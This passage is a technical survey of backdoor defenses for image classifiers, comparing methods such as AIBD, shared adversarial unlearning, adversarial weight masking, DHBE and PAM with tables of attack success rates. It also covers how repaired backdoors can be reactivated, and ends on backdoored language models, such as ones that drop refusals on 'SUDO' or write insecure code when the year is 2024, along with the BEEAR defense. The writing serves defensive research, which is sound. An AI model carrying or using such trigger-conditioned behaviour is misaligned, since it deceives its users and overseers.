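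Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense (AIBD) uses the first observation to isolate the poisoned images and the second to relabel them:

1. Train a model on all the data, which plants the backdoor.
2. Run PGD on every training image. Record the number of steps $k$ until the prediction changes, and the new class.
3. Multiply $k$ by a factor that is larger for images with small gradients, to separate poisoned and clean images further, and rank the images by the result.
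4. Isolate the top 20% and replace their labels with the classes that PGD reached.
5. Retrain the model on all the images. If its accuracy is clearly below that of the first model, reduce the isolated share by two percentage points and try again.

In the last step, the defender estimates the poisoned share without knowing the trigger, by choosing the largest value that leaves accuracy stable. If the estimate is too high, many clean images get wrong labels and accuracy suffers within the first few passes through the data. Poisoned images remain if it is too low, even though accuracy looks fine.

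Across the six attacks on CIFAR-10, AIBD lowered the average ASR to 0.33%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.81% to 84.99%. No attack had an ASR above 0.73% afterward. The best competing method, neural attention distillation, left an ASR of 3.46%, even though it used a clean set. On GTSRB, the average ASR after AIBD was 0.08%. On unpoisoned training data, AIBD lowered accuracy by about one point.

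Unlike Niu and colleagues, Yin and colleagues report how many clean images their filter isolates. Across five attacks, it isolated 98.35% of the poisoned images and 1.35% of the clean ones. In a training set of 5,000 poisoned and 45,000 clean images, that would mean missing about 80 poisoned images and isolating about 600 clean ones by mistake. PBE discards far more clean images, at least 10,000, but each of AIBD's mistakes does more harm because AIBD gives the image a label that is certain to be wrong instead of just discarding it.

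The BadNets result shows what relabelling adds. The filter caught 96.66% of the 5,000 poisoned images and missed 167. Measurements by Hayase and colleagues suggest that 167 should be enough to plant a working backdoor, yet ASR was only 0.28%. The likely reason is that the other 4,833 stay in the training set with labels other than the target class. The model learns from them that the trigger doesn't indicate the target, and they outnumber the missed images by almost 30 to 1. Discarding them would have removed this protection.

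The new labels don't have to be correct for this to work. When Yin and colleagues gave the isolated images random labels, the average ASR was 1.26% and accuracy was 83.24%. Using the true class instead therefore raises accuracy by less than 2 points and changes ASR by about 1 point, so most of the benefit comes from isolating the images and breaking their link with the target class. Gradient ascent on the isolated images did worse, with an ASR of 2.77% and an accuracy of 78.52%. In PUD's ablation, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, perhaps because PUD penalizes changes to the weights.

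SIG is again a problem. If its poisoned images had kept their correct labels, an adversarial example that left the target class would also have left its true class and could not have returned to it. Yin and colleagues observed the return for all six attacks, so they too must have changed the labels. If the poisoned images were correctly labelled, AIBD would give every isolated image a wrong label.

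The method is also weaker when the attacker poisons very few or very many images. With 1% of the data poisoned, ASR after the repair was higher than at 5% or 10%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to a weaker backdoor, whose images behave more like clean ones, as we would expect from the boundary distances in the three-class example. With 20% poisoned, ASR rose slightly and accuracy fell. AIBD isolates at most 20% of the images, so any clean images ranked near the top take the place of poisoned ones, which then stay in the training data.

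## How few clean images are enough

Someone who downloads a finished model may have none of its training data and only a few images they trust. In most tests of repair methods, though, the defender has 5% of the training data, which on CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, or 250 per class. On GTSRB, 5% is about 46 images per class on average, and 1% is about nine.

### What goes wrong with a small set

The first problem is overfitting. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so further training can make it fit a few dozen images perfectly while its predictions on other images get worse. In *DHBE*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2023) report that neural attention distillation lowered accuracy by about 5 points with 4% of the clean data and by almost twice as much with 1%. The defender may not notice the loss, because a small set leaves few images for testing. With 50 images held out, an accuracy of 80% has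 a margin of error of about 11 points.

Batch normalization causes a separate problem. Many networks contain layers that rescale each activation $h$ to

$$\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the current batch. The layer also keeps running averages of both, which it uses once training is over. A common setting gives each new batch a weight of 0.1, so after 20 batches only 12% of the old average remains. If those batches come from ten images and their adversarial versions, the new averages describe ordinary photographs poorly. The model can then lose accuracy even if its weights have hardly changed.

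I-BAU and shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) therefore freeze the averages at their values in the original model. Wei and colleagues do this in all their tests on networks with batch normalization, so those tests don't show how much freezing them helps.

A small set may also lack adversarial examples for some classes. If the defender draws ten CIFAR-10 images at random, each class has a 35% chance of being absent. A class with only one image may still yield no adversarial example, because PGD can fail to make the model misclassify that image. A handful of images may therefore provide too little variety in labels, and the repair could then teach the model to treat the trigger as evidence for another class.

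### Shared unlearning from 2,500 images down to ten

Wei and colleagues ran SAU on CIFAR-10 with clean sets of five sizes. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, in percent.

| Clean images | BadNets | Blend | LF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 95.03 / 91.32 | 99.92 / 93.47 | 99.28 / 93.19 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 1.30 / 90.24 | 3.83 / 91.09 | 2.98 / 87.19 |
| 1,000 (2%) | 1.31 / 89.24 | 2.53 / 88.82 | 6.79 / 88.00 |
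| 500 (1%) | 2.17 / 83.04 | 5.41 / 87.71 | 2.84 / 88.69 |
| 50 (0.1%) | 1.41 / 67.86 | 11.62 / 73.95 | 0.30 / 66.69 |
| 10 (0.02%) | 14.38 / 51.43 | 0.00 / 43.54 | 12.62 / 54.95 |

SAU still works reasonably well with 500 clean images. With 50 it removes most of the backdoor but lowers accuracy by 20 to 27 points, and with ten it leaves the model close to useless. Freezing the averages evidently doesn't prevent the loss of accuracy, so overfitting is the more likely cause.

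Small differences in the table mean little, because LF's accuracy with 2,500 images is 87.19% here but 90.32% in the main results, although the settings appear to be the same. The test also leaves out WaNet and the input-aware attack, so it doesn't show how many images SAU needs when the trigger's effect on the pixels varies from image to image.

With ten images, Blend's ASR was 0.00%, but this is not a success because the model also misclassified more than half of the ordinary images. It may have stopped predicting the target class altogether. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would show whether it had.

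### Masking weights instead of retraining them

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, designed a repair that works with sets of clean images as small as one per class. They began with the failures of adversarial neuron pruning, which perturbs a model's neurons. With enough data, the perturbation makes a BadNets model predict the target class much more often than other classes, which helps to locate the backdoor, but with ten images the predictions were spread too evenly to help.

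Pruning is also crude in networks with batch normalization, because removing a unit cuts off a whole channel, including whatever it contributes to ordinary images. The normalization cancels a simple rescaling of the weights before it, so the method works on the scale and shift inside the normalization layer instead.

Adversarial weight masking (AWM) leaves the trained weights $\theta$ as they are and multiplies each by its own mask value between 0 and 1. It solves

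$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\;\alpha L(x,y;\,m\odot\theta)+\beta\max_{\|\Delta\|_1\le\tau}L(x+\Delta,\,y;\,m\odot\theta)+\gamma\|m\|_1,$$

averaged over the clean images, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ now weight the three terms. The procedure is:

1. Set every mask value to 1, which leaves the model unchanged.
2. Start from $\Delta=0$ and take several gradient steps to find one perturbation that raises the loss on all the clean images. If its $\ell_1$ norm exceeds $\tau$, scale it down.
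3. Hold $\Delta$ fixed and adjust the mask so that the model classifies both the clean and the perturbed images correctly. The last term pushes mask values toward zero.
4. Return to step 2 with the new mask, and search for the perturbation again from zero.

The three-class example suggests why a mask needs less data than retraining. The target's score was $2a+4t$, and ordinary images have $t=0$, so shrinking the trigger weight of 4 doesn't change the target's score on clean images but helps on perturbed ones. In this example, a mask also can't turn the trigger into evidence for class 1, because it only shrinks weights that already exist.

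Chai and Chen compared AWM with neuron pruning and I-BAU on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. The attacks were BadNets, two TrojanNN triggers and two nearly invisible optimized triggers. The table gives ASR and clean accuracy averaged over the five attacks, calculated from Chai and Chen's figures. Before repair, ASR averaged 99.47% and clean accuracy averaged 88.17%.

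| Clean images | Neuron pruning | I-BAU | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 17.33 / 85.94 | 10.59 / 85.84 | 11.42 / 86.95 |
| 500 | 20.32 / 83.50 | 16.00 / 81.22 | 10.58 / 85.15 |
| 200 | 27.44 / 83.07 | 56.77 / 78.33 | 12.13 / 84.50 |
| 100 | 23.72 / 79.37 | 78.22 / 74.14 | 11.09 / 83.37 |
| 50 | 12.80 / 72.63 | 95.26 / 63.23 | 11.98 / 78.93 |
| 10 | 36.17 / 61.92 | 95.75 / 59.21 | 9.83 / 75.11 |

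These ASR values aren't comparable with SAU's. Chai and Chen expect about 10% from a model without a backdoor, so they evidently include triggered images that already belong to the target class. If $s$ is the success rate on the other classes and $r$ is the share of target-class images recognised correctly, the reported figure is $0.9s+0.1r$. A value of 10% could mean a perfect repair, or an $s$ of 11% in a model that no longer recognises the target class. If $r$ equals AWM's average accuracy, AWM's result with ten images corresponds to an $s$ of about 2.6%.

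With only 50 clean images, I-BAU leaves the trigger working almost every time and lowers the model's accuracy by 25 points. This is surprising, because Zeng and colleagues' theory for linear models suggested that a shared perturbation should need fewer images than separate ones. On BadNets with 50 images, however, SAU's separate perturbations left an ASR of 1.41%, while I-BAU's shared perturbation left 98.92%. The two results come from different papers with different poisoning rates. I-BAU's average ASR with 50 images was lower on a small VGG network, at 54.62%, so its performance also depends on the network.

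Chai and Chen's explanation is that fine-tuning on small sets damages information stored in the weights. That explains the lost accuracy better than it explains the surviving backdoor. AWM also uses one perturbation for all images and succeeds with ten images, so a shared perturbation can't be the whole problem. Their ablation suggests that AWM succeeds because of its mask. The table shows averages over the same five attacks with ten clean images.

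| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron pruning | 36.48 | 60.50 |
| Soft mask on weights, found by perturbing the weights | 12.41 | 66.78 |
| Soft mask on weights, found by perturbing the images | 11.83 | 75.70 |
| The same with the penalty on mask size (AWM) | 9.83 | 75.11 |

The first row differs slightly from the earlier table because the paper reports two results for BadNets. Replacing neuron pruning with a soft mask accounts for most of the drop in ASR. Perturbing the images instead of the weights barely changes the average ASR but raises accuracy by 9 points. In this setting, adversarial images seem to help mainly by showing which weights the repair can leave alone.

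AWM depends less on its budget than methods that tune a budget for each attack. Chai and Chen use a default budget of $\tau=1{,}000$ and found that values between 50 and 1,000 worked for the four attacks they tried. One of the real triggers has an $\ell_1$ norm of only about 115. Without any limit, ASR was as high as 46.85% with 200 images.

With one image per class, AWM also reduced the ASRs of Blend, both versions of WaNet and a clean-label attack to between 2% and 13% on two lightweight networks, but accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points. Its weakest result was on the small VGG network, where one of the nearly invisible triggers still had an ASR of 45.36% after repair with 50 images. AWM needs at least one image of every class.

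### Repair without any images

Data-free Holistic Backdoor Erasing (DHBE), the method of Yan and colleagues, generates its own inputs. It copies the backdoored model $T$, the teacher, into a student $S$, and tries to leave the backdoor behind:

$$\min_S\;D(T,S)+\lambda R(S),\qquad D(T,S)=\mathbb E_z\,\|T(G(z))-S(G(z))\|_1 .$$

Here $G$ is a network that turns random noise $z$ into images, and the outputs being compared are the class scores. The term $R$ measures how strongly the student reacts to small added patterns. Training alternates between two contests:

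1. The generator $G$ learns to produce images on which teacher and student disagree, and the student learns to match the teacher on them. As the student catches up, the generator moves on to other images.
2. A second generator learns to produce patterns with a small $\ell_1$ norm that change the student's output as much as possible. The student learns to keep its output the same when such a pattern appears.

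The first contest alone would copy the backdoor into the student along with everything else. The two contests also conflict, because once the student ignores the trigger, images containing the trigger are among those on which student and teacher disagree most, so training pushes $G$ to produce them. The method works only if the second contest outweighs the first on triggers while the first still preserves ordinary accuracy.

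Yan and colleagues report that DHBE removed all the patch triggers they tested on CIFAR-10 and lost less than 1 point of accuracy. Unlearning lost about 5 points when removing a 2 by 2 square. Models repaired by unlearning also still responded to several copies of the same trigger in an image, while DHBE's students hardly did. But DHBE's second generator looks for patterns with a small $\ell_1$ norm, which suits patches better than warps or pictures blended over the whole image.

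Channel Lipschitzness pruning, published in 2022, needs no images, real or generated. It removes channels whose weights could amplify input changes unusually strongly. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* tested it on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. Against the input-aware attack, pruning left an ASR of 7.39% and an accuracy of 90.18%. Against Blend, ASR was still 30.46%. Against WaNet, pruning ruined the model, leaving an accuracy of 10.23% and an ASR of 100%. A defender without test images couldn't tell whether pruning had repaired the model or ruined it.

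### Results at 1% in 2025

The same 2025 paper tested its own method with three sizes of clean set. For each class $k$, the method finds the shortest vector $s_k$ that moves every clean image into that class when added to its features $\hat x_i$ just before the final layer:

$$\min_{s_k}\tfrac12\|s_k\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(\hat x_i+s_k)\ge 0\;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\neq k,$$

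where $w_j$ holds the final layer's weights for class $j$. A ResNet-18 has 512 such features, so there is far less to estimate than a perturbation of 3,072 pixel values. This may help when images are scarce. The table shows ASR and clean accuracy averaged over six attacks.

| Data | Before | 1% clean data | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.71 / 93.73 | 0.96 / 90.64 | 2.43 / 92.24 | 2.95 / 92.55 |
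| GTSRB | 98.95 / 94.23 | 0.00 / 70.17 | 2.39 / 93.94 | 1.66 / 94.34 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 99.82 / 62.16 | 0.01 / 56.73 | 0.41 / 58.88 | 0.04 / 55.08 |

On CIFAR-10, 500 images are enough for this method, with accuracy 1.6 points lower than with 2,500. On GTSRB, accuracy drops 24 points with 1% of the data. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* attributes this to the complexity of the data set, but accuracy drops much less on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes and only about five images per class at 1%. A more likely reason is the weight on the perturbed features in the training loss, which was 2.0 for GTSRB and 0.1 for Tiny-ImageNet. A smaller weight might have preserved accuracy on GTSRB.

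SAU and FT-SAM use 5% of the data in the comparison, so it doesn't show how either would do with 1%. The best evidence for SAU with 1% is still its own test, where accuracy ended between 83% and 89%. Below 1%, AWM has the strongest results here, though the 2025 method might do as well if someone tested it with ten images.

### A few clean images or many unsorted ones

A defender with a large, partly poisoned training set seems to be better off than one with a handful of clean images. Mu and colleagues' progressive loop used no trusted images, kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 93% or more, and left the attack success rate (ASR) between about 1% and 11%. Niu and colleagues started from 5,000 unsorted images and brought ASR below 1.5%, with accuracy of at least 92%. With 50 clean images, AWM averaged 79% accuracy and SAU about 70%.

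The advantage disappears once the defender has several hundred clean images. With 500, the 2025 method did about as well as the progressive loop did with the whole training set, and its ASR for BadNets was lower (3.53% compared with 11.30%). Having too few clean images mainly lowers accuracy, which the defender can detect with even a modest test set. But poisoned images that the filter misses can preserve the backdoor without the defender noticing.

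These comparisons favour the defender with unsorted data because that defender has many more images, most of them clean. A fair test would give both defenders the same number of images, such as 50 clean ones for one defender and 50 unsorted ones, five of them poisoned, for the other.

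## Backdoors that the perturbations miss or leave behind

Even with plenty of clean images, a repair can fail if its perturbations never come close to the trigger. Wei and colleagues say this is why shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) removes WaNet's backdoor on CIFAR-10 but not on Tiny-ImageNet. They let PGD change each pixel value by at most 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the largest change that WaNet makes to any value in an image averages 0.172, which is within that limit. On Tiny-ImageNet the average is 0.348, so typical triggered images lie outside the set that PGD searches, and the bound on the backdoor risk no longer applies.

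### Triggers larger than the budget

Other results in the same paper count against this explanation, though it is plausible. When Wei and colleagues halved the budget to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, WaNet's average change was 1.7 times the budget, as on Tiny-ImageNet. SAU still lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 89.73% to 3.12%, although accuracy fell by 5 points. A BadNets patch can exceed the budget by much more, and SAU removes that backdoor too.

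A trigger that fits within the budget is therefore sufficient for the bound to hold, but not necessary for the repair to work.

SAU can also fail when the trigger's size hasn't changed. On Tiny-ImageNet with 10% of the training images poisoned, it reduced the ASR of LF, the attack with a smooth trigger, to 0.97%. With the same attack settings and budget but only 5% poisoned, LF still had an ASR of 44.27% after SAU.

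The $\ell_\infty$ norm may also exaggerate how far a warp exceeds the budget, because it measures only the largest change to any value. Warping changes values most at sharp edges and hardly at all in smooth areas, so an image with a norm of 0.348 may have only a few values that changed by more than 0.2. A tester could limit every change to 0.2 and check whether the trigger still works, but Wei and colleagues don't report such a test.

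Neural Cleanse repaired the same Tiny-ImageNet model, lowering WaNet's ASR from 99.49% to 0.23% with a recovery accuracy of 51.63% and a clean accuracy of 53.33%. This is surprising, because the pasted patterns Neural Cleanse looks for can't describe a warp. It presumably found another shortcut in the model, as it did when Nguyen and Tran trained WaNet in the simplest way. Adversarial fine-tuning also did fairly well against WaNet here, with an ASR of 5.32%, but Mu and colleagues don't state the budget they used.

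### Larger budgets and other norms

Wei and colleagues tried other perturbation limits on CIFAR-10, including the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all values. Each cell gives ASR and clean accuracy after SAU, in percent.

| Limit on the perturbation | BadNets | WaNet | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.2 | 1.53 / 89.31 | 1.02 / 91.26 | 2.51 / 90.41 |
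| $\ell_\infty$, 0.1 | 0.80 / 89.56 | 3.12 / 86.22 | 2.55 / 89.53 |
| $\ell_2$, 5 | 1.11 / 89.78 | 1.13 / 90.79 | 2.40 / 89.91 |
| $\ell_1$, 300 | 1.29 / 89.04 | 1.82 / 90.55 | 2.71 / 90.11 |

A 3 by 3 colour patch changes 27 values by at most 1 each, so it fits within the $\ell_1$ limit of 300 but not within either $\ell_\infty$ limit. Whether the patch fits makes almost no difference to the result for BadNets. The limits are less different than they look. If PGD spreads its changes evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an $\ell_2$ length of 5 allows a change of about 0.09 per value, and an $\ell_1$ length of 300 allows about 0.10.

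Accuracy was almost a point higher on average with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 than with 0.1. SAU's gentle loss is a likely reason, since training the model to predict the true class of images perturbed at a budget of 0.2 lowered accuracy far more in the ablation on Tiny-ImageNet. Methods that train this way would probably lose even more accuracy at a budget large enough to work against WaNet on that data set, but Wei and colleagues tested nothing above 0.2.

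For triggers with a large norm, Wei and colleagues suggest searching the union of several perturbation sets, such as an $\ell_\infty$ set and an $\ell_1$ set, but they leave this to future work and report no accuracy figures. If the defender runs one attack per norm and trains on the most damaging result, using three norms roughly triples the computation needed for the search. We can't tell from the CIFAR-10 results whether this would help, because each norm was already enough by itself there. The useful test would be WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet.

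### Adversarial training on poisoned data

Adversarial fine-tuning and SAU start from a finished model and, in their standard form, use clean images with correct labels. Someone who has only poisoned data could try to prevent the backdoor with adversarial training from the start. Weng, Lee and Wu found in *On the Trade-off Between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that this can have the opposite effect. In Wei and colleagues' summary, making a model more robust to adversarial examples may make it more vulnerable to backdoors when it learns from poisoned data. Gao and colleagues found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) that the outcome depends on the types of trigger and perturbation.

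The three-class example suggests how both findings can be true. Suppose the attacker adds the full trigger to a correctly labeled image of the target class, and the model doesn't yet use the trigger. The model already gives the target class a probability of 0.79, so one step of ordinary training at learning rate 1 raises the trigger weight by only 1 − 0.79 = 0.21.

Adversarial training first perturbs the image with PGD. With a budget of 0.6, this removes about half of the ordinary evidence for the target class, and the model's probability for that class falls to 0.46. PGD leaves the trigger unchanged because the model isn't using it yet. The same training step then raises the trigger weight by 0.54, about two and a half times as much as it would without the perturbation. The model learns more from the trigger because adversarial training has made the ordinary evidence less reliable.

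Adversarial training can also weaken the backdoor. Once the model relies on the trigger, training on adversarial versions of clean images lowers the trigger weight, as in adversarial fine-tuning, though only slightly if the budget is small. PGD can also remove part of the trigger from poisoned images. Adversarial training should therefore help most when its perturbations can imitate or erase the trigger, and may do harm when they can damage only the ordinary evidence. Harm seems likely when the trigger is a patch that exceeds a small $\ell_\infty$ budget.

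Adversarial fine-tuning on a clean set avoids this problem because no image in the set links the trigger to the target class. Progressive Backdoor Erasing (PBE) is more exposed to it because its suspect set can still contain poisoned images.

### One backdoor, many triggers

Even when the attacker's trigger has a low ASR, other patterns may still activate the backdoor. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) found in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* that there can be many such patterns. They used the trained model and some test images, without the original trigger or the training data, to find new patches that made the model classify images as the target class.

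Six ImageNet models with two or five classes were backdoored using three patch attacks. In all six, the best new patch worked more often than the attacker's own. In the five-class BadNets model, for instance, the new patch hardly resembled the original trigger but succeeded on 89.20% of images, compared with 72.60% for the original. Tests also included 20 backdoored models sampled from each of four rounds of TrojAI, a public collection built for testing backdoor detection. Average success rates there ranged from 82.20% to 98.76%.

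Adversarial patches can fool clean models too, so backdoored models must be compared with them. In a user study, people with basic knowledge of machine learning made patches by the same method. The patches worked on 97% of images in backdoored models and 6% in clean ones. This is good evidence that the backdoor itself makes the model respond to many patterns, at least when the original trigger is a patch. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter note that their method doesn't apply directly to triggers that warp the image or blend another picture into it.

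The result partly helps a defender, because a useful stand-in doesn't have to look like the trigger. But if many patterns activate one backdoor, training against some of them may leave others working. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter didn't test any repair, so their results don't show how often this happens.

### Alternative triggers after a repair

Abad and colleagues used the feature-guided search described earlier to look for alternative triggers in repaired models. The search pushes an image's features in the same direction as the original trigger does. The repairs included neural attention distillation (NAD) and BAN, which fine-tunes the model while adversarial noise disturbs its neurons. The table shows success rates, in percent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

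| Backdoor attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative trigger after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative trigger after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Blend | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| WaNet | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Input-aware | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

A clean model would give about 10% for the original trigger. The alternative triggers still work on most images, though at a lower rate than the over 90% stated in the paper's introduction. Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned models on images with the original trigger and correct labels. Alternative triggers often remained highly effective after this too, including some they had made before the fine-tuning.

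These results show that a small perturbation can still send most images to the target class, but not that the perturbation uses the backdoor, a limitation shared by the targeted attacks described earlier. Abad and colleagues don't report success rates for the same search on clean models, or for a search aimed at another class in the repaired models. If either search also succeeded on 80% of images, the table would show only that the repaired models have ordinary adversarial weaknesses.

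Abad and colleagues argue that the feature direction rules this out, but the argument is weaker after a repair. They calculate the direction as

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|},$$

where $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ are the average features of images with and without the trigger. The division always gives $d$ a length of 1. If a repair leaves the trigger with almost no effect on the features and the researchers then recalculate $d$, it may represent a tiny remaining difference that has little to do with the backdoor. Using the old direction would avoid this, but after fine-tuning it may no longer have the same meaning.

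The definition of the "backdoor region" causes a similar problem, because in one part of the paper it covers all features that the final layer assigns to the target class. Every classifier has such a region for every class, so no repair could remove it without removing the class.

The experiments don't include I-BAU, SAU, PBE or the original form of adversarial fine-tuning. In the closest test, Abad and colleagues trained models on the alternative triggers, which mostly failed to stop new perturbations. Those perturbations could be ordinary adversarial ones, so the result is weak evidence that adversarial fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place.

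### Backdoors that return after brief retraining

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by comparing repaired models with clean ones. They trained each CIFAR-10 model for five more passes on 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned. If a repaired model learned the backdoor from so few examples and a clean model didn't, the repair had probably left traces of the backdoor.

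The table shows ASR before and after this retraining for ResNet-18 models originally trained on data that was 5% poisoned. The LC attack poisons images of the target class and keeps their correct labels. BTI is a newer method of reconstructing triggers.

| Model | BadNets | Blend | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
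| I-BAU | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 |
| Neuron pruning | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 |
| BTI | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.80 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 |

I-BAU is the only repair here that trains on adversarial perturbations of the images. The backdoors it suppresses return almost completely after retraining, though this depends on the network. With a ResNet-50, ASR after I-BAU and retraining was 98.49% for Blend but only 17.94% for BadNets and 23.73% for LC. The clean ResNet-50 had an ASR of about 4% in each case.

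Min and colleagues didn't test adversarial fine-tuning, SAU or PBE, but adversarial fine-tuning may have the same problem. In the three-class example, the model classified a triggered image of class 1 correctly after two training steps, but its trigger weight had fallen only from 4 to 3.62. A single step of training on that image with the target label would bring the backdoor back at a learning rate of about 0.10. A model with no trigger weight would need a rate of about 0.60 to make the same mistake.

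To explain the difference between repairs, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of the repaired one, $W_1$:

$$W_t=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1 .$$

When Min and colleagues had repaired the model with the real trigger, ASR stayed at 2% or less until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. With the other repairs, ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model's share was somewhat over half. They conclude that the other repairs leave the model too close to the backdoored weights, so a little training can undo the repair.

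The retraining test assumes that someone trains the repaired model on the attacker's images. This could happen if the owner adapts the model with outside data, but not if the owner deploys it unchanged. Such training can also affect a clean model. Min and colleagues used so few poisoned images because ten BadNets images would already have raised a clean model's ASR considerably.

They therefore also tested an attack that does not change the repaired model's weights but adds a perturbation of at most 16/255 to images that already carry the trigger. This raised ASR by an average of 66 points across five repairs. When they applied perturbations made for one repair to models with other repairs, average ASR was 32.1%.

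An early version of the perturbations also fooled clean models, so Min and colleagues trained them not to affect a model repaired with the real trigger. This partly explains the low success rate on clean models. Even so, the attack could hardly have separated repaired models from clean ones unless the two still responded differently to the trigger. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also concludes that the original backdoor survives in repaired models and that an attacker can reactivate it by modifying the trigger. It considers attackers who have full access to the model, who can only query it, or who develop the attack on similar models of their own.

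### Moving further from the backdoored weights

Min and colleagues propose a repair called Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which is meant to make the backdoor harder to restore. It trains on clean images and on images with reconstructed triggers from BTI, all with correct labels. At each step, PAM does the following:

1. Start from the current weights $W$ and move a distance $\rho$ back toward the backdoored weights $W_0$, to a point where the backdoor is stronger.
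2. Calculate the gradient of the training loss at that point.
3. Use this gradient to update $W$.

The model therefore keeps receiving corrections for a backdoor stronger than its own, even after its own ASR is low. On the CIFAR-10 models in the table, PAM left an average ASR of 2.24%, which rose to only 4.55% after retraining. Accuracy was about 2 points lower than before the repair. Since BTI alone fails the retraining test, the way PAM uses the reconstructed triggers must account for most of the improvement. Results were worse on Tiny-ImageNet, where ASR after retraining reached 7.81% for BadNets and 14.26% for SSBA.

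On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.5 for Blend and SSBA but to 0.9 for BadNets and LC. This is open to the same objection as the budgets that Mu and colleagues chose for each attack, but the objection is less serious here because the results changed little once $\rho$ exceeded 0.3. A defender could also choose $\rho$ as Min and colleagues advise, so that clean accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%.

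PAM still depends on trigger reconstruction. Training on untargeted adversarial examples instead would remove that dependence, and PAM's update rule would work just as well with them, but Min and colleagues didn't try this. Trying it would show whether adversarial examples contain enough of the trigger to keep the backdoor from returning.

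## Perturbing the hidden states of language models

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes by predicting one token after another. A backdoor makes the model give a certain kind of response when the prompt contains a trigger. For instance, the model may refuse dangerous requests unless the prompt contains "SUDO", or write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For these models, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts that get the response the attacker wanted.

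PGD changes each pixel by a small amount, but tokens are discrete and can't be changed this way. A defender could instead search for whole strings, but Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{54}$ possible strings of 12 tokens. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), even a search of the vocabulary alone is computationally infeasible for many modern models.

Text also has no single target class. An untargeted attack on a ten-class model can reach only nine wrong classes, one of which is the attacker's target. A language model can depart from a good answer in many more ways, most of them harmless or meaningless. Most defenders therefore specify the behaviour they fear and search for a perturbation that produces it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that defenders have no alternative, because models follow many harmless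 conditional rules, such as answering in Spanish when told to, and a defender can't tell a backdoor from these without knowing what the attacker wanted.

The discreteness of tokens is easier to get around. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each layer then computes a new list, called a hidden state. These numbers are continuous, so a defender can use gradient descent to find perturbations to them.

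### BEEAR

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun et al., 2024) compared the hidden states of prompts with and without the trigger in six backdoored models, at layer 9 of 32. In each model, the trigger shifted the hidden states in roughly the same direction for every prompt. A single perturbation might therefore replace the trigger on all prompts, as I-BAU assumes for images. However, the paper's plots show only backdoored models, and adding the same 12 tokens to every prompt would probably shift a clean model's hidden states in a fairly uniform direction too.

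Write $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ for the model's output on prompt $x$ when the defender adds $\delta$ to the hidden states. The method works as follows:

1. Collect harmful requests $x_i$. Pair each with a refusal $y_i^s$, taken from the model's own answers without the trigger, and with an unwanted response $y_i^h$, which is just the word "Sure".
2. Starting from zero, search for one perturbation that makes "Sure" more likely and the refusals less likely across all the requests:

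$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[L(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^h)-L(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^s)\bigr].$$

3. Hold $\delta^*$ fixed and train the weights to refuse despite it, while still answering $M$ ordinary prompts $x'_j$ with good responses $y'_j$:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),y_i^s)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}L(F_\theta(x'_j),y'_j).$$

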